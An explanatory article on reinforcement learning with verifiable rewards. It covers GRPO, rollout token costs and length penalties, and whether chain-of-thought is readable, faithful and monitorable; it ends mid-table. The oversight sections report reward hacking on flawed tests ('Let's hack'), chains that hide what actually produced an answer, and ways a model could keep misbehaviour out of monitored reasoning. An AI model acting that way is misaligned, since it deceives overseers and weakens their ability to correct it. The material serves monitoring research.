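# Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards: Token Cost and the Readability of Chain-of-Thought

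## What are verifiable rewards, and what would make written reasoning trustworthy?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model attempts each task several times, usually writing out its reasoning before it answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), helps models solve hard problems. People who oversee AI systems also hope to learn from it what a model is about to do and why.

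A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces a chain of thought this way, like any other output. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to many different chains and answers, and RLVR depends on that variation.

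The method became prominent with two models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which averaged 74% on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and an account of its training, and much of the industry soon adopted the approach. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models.

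### One problem from prompt to update

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, uses the example of adding up all prime numbers less than 20. The correct answer is 77. Suppose the model makes four complete attempts, or rollouts, at this prompt.

| Rollout | What the reasoning does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 | 77 | 1 | +1 |
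| 2 | Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Counts 9 as a prime and leaves out 2 and 7 | 77 | 1 | +1 |

The checker is a short program that finds the model's final answer, written in an agreed format such as a box, and compares it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against tests. A function for Fibonacci numbers, for instance, must return 55 for the tenth. Many different programs could pass, which is why Lambert and the other developers of Tulu 3 called these rewards "verifiable" rather than "ground truth", their first idea. Not every task allows such a check. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct wording, so developers usually train a second model on human preferences to score explanations.

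The reward alone does not tell the training algorithm how unusual a success was. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, therefore compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the resulting score, the advantage, as

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where r is the reward of the rollout. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, −1, −1 and +1. This takes the standard deviation over all four rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by three instead of four inside the standard deviation would shrink the advantages to about 0.87 in size and leave their signs alone.

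The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in rollouts 1 and 4 more probable in their contexts and the tokens in rollouts 2 and 3 less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A cap on the change in probabilities keeps a single batch from moving the model too far, and DeepSeek's version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step, and generating this text takes a large part of the method's compute.

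If all four rollouts had ended in 77, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. The same happens when every rollout fails. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate, because it uses its full budget of tokens and the model learns nothing from it.

Rollout 4 makes two reasoning errors that cancel out, so it earns the same advantage as the flawless rollout 1. The update therefore makes "9 is a prime" a little more likely. Over thousands of problems, bad arithmetic seldom produces the right number, so training tends to favour sound methods because they lead to correct answers more often. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is clear, complete or accurate about where the answer came from.

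When training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek deliberately rewarded correct answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". It added only a format reward for placing the reasoning between two markers, regardless of its content. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had observed that, in large-scale training, models tend to produce outputs that score well with such a judge without solving the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

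### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

What would make text from such a process worth trusting? Researchers use several words for this, sometimes interchangeably, and the differences are important.

Readability, which many papers call legibility, is how easily a person or another model can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade it from 0 to 4, where 4 means that someone with the user's language skills can follow everything. The grade does not depend on correctness, so a confused chain full of dead ends can still score 4. A chain in a language other than the prompt's scores 0, however good its reasoning. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. When they encoded good chains as strings of letters and digits,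 legibility fell sharply. When they deleted paragraphs, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed perfectly legible.

There is no common measure of chain-of-thought legibility yet. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on the legibility of their models' chains of thought but define legibility differently, so their figures may not be comparable.

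Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, this may be the worst case. The judge could not catch this by reading carefully, because anyone who understood the program well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out.

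A chain can be readable and unfaithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 post on research at Anthropic, includes a math example in which the company's model Claude settled on the number the calculation should reach before producing steps that led to it. Similarly, a model that picked up 77 from a hint in the prompt could correctly write out the addition of the eight primes. The arithmetic would be correct, but the chain would still mislead readers about where the answer came from. Anthropic compares this to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam and then hands in a derivation that never mentions the note.

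Written reasoning can also be hard to read but trustworthy. A fifth rollout might consist of "素数<20: 2 3 5 7→17, 28, 41, 再+17=58, →77 ok", where the Chinese words mean "prime" and "then". An English reader would struggle with this mixture of languages, which did occur in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning. But if a researcher changed the 41 to 40 halfway through and the model went on to finish at 76, that would be good evidence that the model was computing with the written totals. On the scales of Emmons and colleagues, the mixture of languages would lower this chain's legibility score, but it could still get full marks for coverage.

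Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers look for evidence of it in the model's internal activations or its behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as faithful when the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests behaviour by showing a predictor the model's chain and answer for one question, then having it forecast the model's answer to a slightly altered question. If the chain reflects how the model works, seeing it should improve the forecast.

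*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) follows Guan and colleagues in defining monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". The monitor may be a person or another model. The property might be whether a program cheats on its tests, whether the model used a particular theorem, or whether a hint swayed its answer. Whether a chain of thought is monitorable therefore depends on who is monitoring it and what they are trying to predict.

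Li and colleagues tried to show in practice that faithfulness and monitorability are separate properties. In one study, models analysed computer code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for random signals, which suggests that the stated step had some connection with the computation. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the chain, the model's answer and the reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Two human graders with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the jury was responsible for at least part of the failure.

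In their other study, a monitor could detect when an appeal to authority in the prompt had changed a model's answer, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The effect in the first study has borderline statistical significance, and in the second, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the chain may have added nothing. Still, a monitor can in principle miss what a faithful chain contains, or succeed when the chain is not faithful.

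### Why overseers read the chain

When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that the chain of thought, if "faithful and legible", would let developers "read the mind" of the model and, for example, look for signs that it was manipulating a user. OpenAI concluded that it could not train the chain to comply with its policies or to please users, because the model needed freedom to express its reasoning unaltered. It also decided to show users a summary instead of the raw text.

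The fullest statement of the case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Training pushes a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless. When the reward depends only on results, most of that pressure doesn't apply to the chain of thought, so it may contain things that the answers would conceal, including an intention to misbehave. Models caught exploiting a flawed test have written phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor that finds such a phrase can block the response, substitute a safer action or refer the matter to a person.

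Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, of quite different strength, to expect a model's written reasoning to be revealing. One is necessity, which follows from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each token, and results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through a token that the model writes and then reads back. When a calculation has more successive steps than the stack can hold, the model must therefore write intermediate results into the text, which serves as working memory. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning of this kind. Models also tend to use the text much as people would, because they first learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

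Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that each step in this argument can fail. The tokens might acquire meanings that people cannot decode. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Even on a hard task, the model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning, leaving the incriminating part in its activations.

Bürger and colleagues found a related gap in an experiment on medical diagnosis. They chose cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain, so it could not have reached the answer first and justified it afterwards. Then they removed single facts from the patient's record and counted how often the right diagnosis still appeared. If it appears in 50 of 100 attempts with a fact and 40 of 100 without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. For thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%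 of correct answers by this measure, and a record field about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never gave either as a reason.

This weakens the inference that if a model needed its chain of thought, the chain will show what mattered. It does not refute the argument about planning, because a patient's sex can influence many small judgements without being mentioned, while a plan to sabotage a system presumably cannot work that way. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to succeed when a behaviour requires a long enough sequence of steps devoted to it, but they tested only harmless tasks, on models with at most 31 billion parameters.

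The other reason is propensity. A model may tend to "think out loud" even when it does not need to. This can expose misbehaviour on easy tasks, but the tendency could change if the model became aware that its chain was being monitored, or if a length penalty, which favours correct answers reached in fewer tokens, trained it to omit the step that reveals the misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. An innocent-looking chain is therefore weak evidence of safety on tasks that need no written reasoning.

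They recommend monitoring as an addition to other safeguards and call the opportunity fragile. One of their worries is RLVR itself. Earlier training relied mostly on text that people had written or rated, which kept a model's language close to theirs. Rewarding correct answers does not have this effect, and it shapes the model more as developers devote more of their computing power to it.

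## Why does this kind of training use so many tokens?

Four factors determine how many tokens a training run generates: the prompts in each step, the rollouts for each prompt, the tokens in each rollout and the number of steps. With 512 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout, a single step takes

512 × 16 × 10,000 = 81,920,000 tokens,

or about 82 million. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 82 billion.

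None of these factors is easy to reduce. GRPO compares several rollouts per prompt and needs many on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, four attempts have a 19% chance of including a success, while sixteen have a 56% chance. Using many prompts prevents luck on a few problems from having too much influence on the update. Rollouts are long because hard problems take long reasoning, and they often grow longer as training proceeds. Because each update is capped, the model needs many steps to change much.

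### What published runs have used

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the run that produced the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768. One set of chips (the generator) produced the rollouts, and another (the trainer) updated the model.

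| Stage | Tokens processed | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 trillion | 1,050,287 | 1,423 |
| RLVR, generator | – | 68,500 | 86 |
| RLVR, trainer | 18.7 billion | 27,400 | 12 |

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict existing text. The RLVR trainer processed 0.3% as many tokens as pre-training did, but RLVR took 9% as many GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). RLVR therefore used about 29 times as many GPU-hours per token. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the generator may have written tokens that never reached the trainer.

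The table covers only the final run. Across the whole Olmo 3 project, which included smaller models, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, more than 90% of which went to experiments and failed runs.

Some newer runs are far larger. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training batches of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Five to seven such batches would equal the entire Olmo run. The training includes agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many turns, so some of these tokens are presumably tool output rather than text the model wrote. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for an RL run of 40 steps, compared with about 25,000 for the main phase of the model's continued pre-training.

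### Why a generated token costs so much

Part of the difference in cost per token is extra arithmetic. For a model with N parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that writing a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes another 6N. Comparing the model with a reference copy, as DeepSeek did, adds 2N, for a total of 10N. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 82 billion tokens, this comes to about 2.6 × 10²² operations. Pre-training takes about 6N per token, so the extra arithmetic explains a factor of 1.7 at most. Most of the 29-fold difference in the Olmo run must come from the chips working more slowly.

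In pre-training, the whole text exists in advance, so the chips can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. In a rollout, the model cannot start on token 5,001 until it has generated token 5,000. For each new token, the chips must again read the model's parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens from memory. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed.

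At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64 gigabytes, all of which a chip must read from memory to generate each token. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so on a single chip each token takes at least 19 milliseconds and a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes more than three minutes. Generation is affordable only because a chip can write many rollouts at once and share each reading of the parameters among them. Even so, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with 15–35% for pre-training.

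Developers can't save tokens by generating the rollouts once and reusing them throughout training, because the model changes with every update. It may have stopped making the mistakes in the old rollouts and started making others. GRPO can correct for small changes by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the weight is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Gholipour and colleagues explain that as the two versions drift apart, the weights vary more and the corrected update becomes noisier. Training therefore soon needs new rollouts.

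The longest rollouts cause a further delay. In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the update waits until every rollout in the batch has finished. In one batch of 512, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% of rollouts finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run up to the token limit. As the short rollouts finish, each reading of the parameters produces tokens for fewer rollouts, so the chips run inefficiently at the end of the step, when only a handful of long rollouts remain. Extra chips help only a little, because the tokens of one rollout must be generated one after another.

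The share of a training step spent generating responses depends heavily on the workload. Gholipour and colleagues timed the first 60 steps of synchronous GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 chips. Generation took 49% of the time, or 58% when they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning. The earlier studies they cite put the share higher, at about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. This is partly because Gholipour and colleagues copied their original response lengths from the traffic of a commercial service, where answers are fairly short.

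Agent tasks add time spent waiting for tools. In an experiment on software-engineering problems, *PEARL* (2026) measured generation's share at 81.8%, even though generation ran on four times as many chips as training. The costs of *MiMo-V2.6* are split more evenly, with 43.8% for generation, 43.5% for training and 12.7% for a grader that examines the agents' work in more detail than a pass/fail test. Generation usually takes the largest share, but that share can be less than half.

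### Groups that produce no signal

Some of this expensive text goes into degenerate groups, which teach the model nothing. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where the first term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds and the second covers groups in which every attempt fails. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 50%, it happens about once in 33,000 groups. At 90% it happens 19% of the time, and at 99% it happens 85% of the time. The figures are the same for success rates of 10% and 1%, except that nearly all of these groups consist of failures.

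The waste grows as the model masters its training problems, unless developers supply harder ones. It is also greater than one would expect from the average success rate. If the model always solves nine prompts out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average is 90%, but it learns nothing because the rewards within each group are identical.

Some groups with mixed results are more useful than others. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) proves that, for versions of GRPO without the reference penalty, a prompt's largest possible contribution to the update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. This limit is highest when answers are evenly split between right and wrong, and about half as high when a group has 15 successes and one failure.

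### How much can one reward teach?

Even a balanced group provides little information for its length. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training.

The comparison relies on the standard measure of information, which counts how surprising an outcome is. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so one side of a fair coin carries 1 bit and a one-in-four event carries 2. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its pass/fail reward carries on average

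H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. This is the binary entropy. Its slope is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive below p = 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. The maximum is therefore H(0.5) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. At a success rate of 90%, a failure is informative, at 3.32 bits, but occurs only one time in ten, while each success carries just 0.15 bits. The average is 0.47.

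| Success rate | Most information per rollout, on average | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 75% or 25% | 0.81 bits | 1% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |

GRPO uses less information than even this limit allows. When all sixteen attempts at a prompt with a 90% success rate succeed, the results carry 2.4 bits of information in principle, but GRPO uses none of it.

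In pre-training, the model predicts each token and then receives the real one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Once a model has learned a good deal about language, it can predict most of that information from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. In RLVR, the model writes the rollout itself, so the only new information is the reward, which carries at most one bit. Over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pre-training. If an agent's attempt takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

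The run of 82 billion tokens includes about 8.2 million rollouts, so its rewards could carry at most 8.2 million bits, or about one megabyte. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would provide about 31 gigabytes.

These numbers are upper limits, as Ord points out, and a model may learn much less than they allow. Ord checks the pre-training figure against GPT-4, which had about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, giving it room to store roughly 3 bits per token. This makes the estimate plausible, but a model's capacity does not show how much it learned.

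Partial credit can raise the limit on how much information RL gets from a reward. If a checker runs a program against ten tests and rewards the number it passes, there are eleven possible rewards, so each reward can carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits in theory, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Either improvement is small relative to 10,000 tokens.

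A more serious objection is that bits differ in value. Pre-training includes the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, which hardly anyone needs a model to know, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. A few relevant bits can also have a large effect when the model already has the necessary skills and training only has to favour some of them. For example, 20 bits are enough to single out one option among a million. Ord accepts that the argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems. He guesses that RL teaches narrow skills deeply but adds little breadth, which would explain how it succeeds in mathematics and programming despite providing so little information.

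The information argument explains why RLVR needs so much text for each lesson, but it does not predict how much a lesson will improve the model.

### Does more reinforcement learning keep paying?

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published of o1's performance on competition mathematics. With 100 times as much compute for answering, o1's score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much compute for RL training, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the training line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a later chart that includes o1's successor, o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which agrees reasonably well with that estimate.

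Such increases were affordable at first because RL was a tiny part of the total training cost. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were approaching this point. He expected most further gains from RL to require longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

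Ord regards the poor scaling as consistent with the low information content of rewards, but the two are only loosely connected. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training throughout, every level of performance would take 10,000 times more compute, and the curve would be no flatter. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training. This would happen if rollouts got longer as training went on, because each reward would be spread over more and more tokens.

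Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), questions Ord's 10,000-fold figure. The figure rests on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although the study used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100.

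The reply also disputes that long reasoning will remain expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models that make this possible.

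This answers the worry about permanent costs better than the claim about where the gains come from, because Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. A falling price for old capabilities also doesn't make training at the frontier cheap. Still, scaling RL remained useful as of October 2026, when *MiMo-V2.6* credited larger RL runs, along with more varied tasks and better grading, for a major improvement in capability.

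### Savings that leave the text alone

Developers can reduce token use with a length penalty, but the penalty changes what the model writes. Other methods reduce the compute needed to generate or use rollouts without rewarding shorter or different reasoning.

The most common way to avoid waiting for long rollouts is asynchronous generation. One set of chips generates rollouts continuously while another updates the model with whichever rollouts have finished. This matters most for agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took longer than an hour. *MOLT* (2026), which presents software for training agents, measured asynchronous training as 2.4 times faster than synchronous training.

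The drawback is that the data become stale. In the Beam run, tokens came from a version of the model that was on average five updates behind the trainer. In some systems, a rollout continues under new parameters after an update, so several versions of the model can write parts of one chain of thought. *DORA* (2026) warns that this can degrade performance, and instead keeps several versions of the model running side by side. It is unclear how much staleness is safe. Most systems fix one limit on staleness and report one result, according to Gholipour and colleagues, and nobody has compared the systems at equal lags.

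Asynchrony also cannot speed up token generation itself. Morrison and colleagues found that the trainer chips in the fully asynchronous Olmo 3 run still sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts.

Speculative decoding addresses that limit. A faster draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in one pass, so a single reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. In the exact versions, the full model keeps a predicted token only if it is consistent with its own random draw, which leaves the probabilities of all possible chains unchanged. One system that Gholipour and colleagues review trains its draft model on idle chips, with a reported speed-up of 1.7 to 2.1 times for the whole process. The gain shrinks when the full model changes quickly, because the draft model's predictions become less accurate.

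Better scheduling can help too. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout, *TAILROLL* (2026) reduced the time per step by 22%, from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cut the idle share of generation from 74% to under 6% by updating the model on short rollouts first and interrupting long ones. This kind of scheduling can affect the text, because interrupting mostly long rollouts would bias the training data towards short answers. To prevent this, the scheduler has to finish all the prompts in a set before it loads new ones.

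Prompt filtering avoids training on groups whose rollouts all get the same reward, since these provide no signal. The simplest version generates rollouts for extra prompts, discards the uniform groups and continues until the batch is full of useful ones, but generating the discarded text still costs money. Other methods predict which prompts will give mixed results. One of these, GRESO, skips prompts based on their past rewards. Gholipour and colleagues report in their survey that it needs up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts for about the same quality.

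A prompt has no past rewards to use the first time it appears, yet Jiang and colleagues found that the first pass through the data could produce around 80% of the final improvement. Their method, VIGOR, therefore samples a few rollouts for every prompt, then more for the prompts whose rewards vary most. It reached its target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts, and matched GRPO's final result in programming with 1.49 times fewer.

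Filtering changes which problems the model is trained on. When developers permanently remove a prompt because the model solves it reliably, they will not notice if the model later loses that ability. Some methods avoid this by returning to old prompts or by giving them fewer rollouts instead of none.

The trainer can also learn from only some of the tokens in each rollout. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) still score the complete answer but cut each rollout at a random point before the update. The random cut gives every token some chance of inclusion, whereas always keeping the first half would exclude the end of the reasoning, where the model often checks its work. The method divides each token's contribution by its chance of inclusion, so a token with a one-in-four chance counts four times as much when it is included. This keeps the average update the same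 as with the full text, though individual updates are noisier.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, this matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO while using about half the tokens for learning. It cut the time for update calculations by 29% and peak memory use by 18%. But the model still has to write every rollout in full. If generation takes 70% of a step, saving 29% of the remaining time shortens the step by only about 9%.

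## Why do chains of thought grow longer, and what is lost when they are shortened?

During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, responses grew steadily longer, until the model was writing "hundreds to thousands of tokens" to work through a problem. The reward covered only the answer and its format, but the model learned to think longer because doing so led to more correct answers. DeepSeek described this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts, accuracy rose along with length, and the model began to reconsider its earlier steps, often after a "wait" or an "alternatively".

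Chains of thought do not grow in every training run. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response became shorter during training for two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Whether chains grow depends on whether longer reasoning solves more of the training problems and on how the training formula treats length.

### When longer reasoning earns more reward

The rollout that answered 75 had left 2 out of the primes below 20. If it had rechecked the list, it would probably have found the omission and reached 77. When rollouts that include such a check succeed more often than those that don't, the update makes checking more probable. Checking takes tokens, so the chains grow even though the reward does not depend on length.

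If the token limit during training is too low, it cuts off long rollouts before they reach an answer, and they receive no reward even when the reasoning was sound. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes how the developers of DeepScaleR raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000, and performance improved each time. Some of that improvement presumably came from the additional training. Responses can level off well below the limit. They settled at about 9,000 tokens in one project with a limit of 24,000, and at about 5,000 in another with a limit of 16,000.

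Length alone does not improve accuracy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a small model that answers questions about images. Training had failed to produce long reasoning, so the researchers rewarded longer responses directly. The responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### Length that comes from the formula

The other cause of growth lies in the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the model. GRPO sums the contributions of a rollout's tokens and divides by the rollout's length before averaging over the group. If we ignore the probability ratios and the cap on changes, each token in a rollout of length L with advantage A has weight A/L.

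Consider two wrong answers to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1.

| | 100-token wrong answer | 1,000-token wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −1 | −1 |
| Weight per token, dividing by the answer's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Weight per token, dividing by the 1,100 tokens of both | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |

Both answers failed, but GRPO pushes down each token of the short one ten times as hard. Another "wait" that prolongs a failing attempt is therefore penalised very little. For correct answers, dividing by length favours brevity, because each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of +0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token answer only +0.001. The formula therefore encourages short correct answers and long wrong ones. The last row of the table shows the remedy used in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens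 in the group.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out a small gap in this argument. A longer answer's penalty is divided by a larger number, but it is also summed over more tokens, so the total need not shrink. The paper still proves, with a different argument, that a negative advantage encourages longer responses.

The predicted pattern appears in practice. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong responses were notably longer than its correct ones, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a similar, large gap after training a small model with GRPO's division. Neither result establishes the cause, because hard questions lead to both long responses and mistakes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides more direct evidence, finding that training on correct and incorrect responses together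 produced longer outputs than training on the correct ones alone. The paper concludes that people have mistaken longer wrong answers for a sign that the model was "learning to reason".

The size of this effect is disputed. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it is modest in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect rollouts roughly balance within a step. It is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that weights whole responses instead of single tokens, where it shortens responses because correct rollouts dominate the update. The direction also depends on how hard the training questions are. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) explains that a hard training set produces many wrong rollouts, so training favours longer responses until the model can solve most of the questions.

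Nobody has worked out how much of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length came from each cause. The claim that it came "solely" from one is hard to defend if training used the standard GRPO formula. The mixture of causes is good news for anyone who wants models to use fewer tokens, because some of the added length never helped solve problems.

### Rewarding shorter correct answers

A developer can ask for brevity by including length in the reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used

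reward = correctness × (1 − α · sigmoid(z)), with z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation.

Correctness is 1 or 0. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for the same prompt. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. With α = 0.2, a group of four might look like this:

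| Rollout | Tokens | z | sigmoid(z) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | −1.22 | 0.23 | 0.95 | +0.37 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Correct | 3,000 | +1.22 | 0.77 | 0.85 | +0.23 |
| Wrong | 500 | – | – | 0 | −0.90 |

The wrong answer is the shortest but earns no reward for being short. Because α is below 1, even an extremely long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. The formula compares solutions of the same problem, so it does not penalise hard problems for needing long solutions.

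This scheme would fail if the advantages were divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, as they are in ordinary GRPO. Suppose the group contained only the three correct rollouts. After the division, their advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With α = 0.02 the rewards would be almost identical, but the division would magnify the differences and give the same advantages. α, which is meant to control the penalty, would have no effect, and training would discourage a long correct answer about as strongly as it normally discourages a wrong one. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, length and accuracy both fell rapidly, so they left it out.

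They trained two models that had learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. The training took only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, on school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and a competition (AIME 2024):

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
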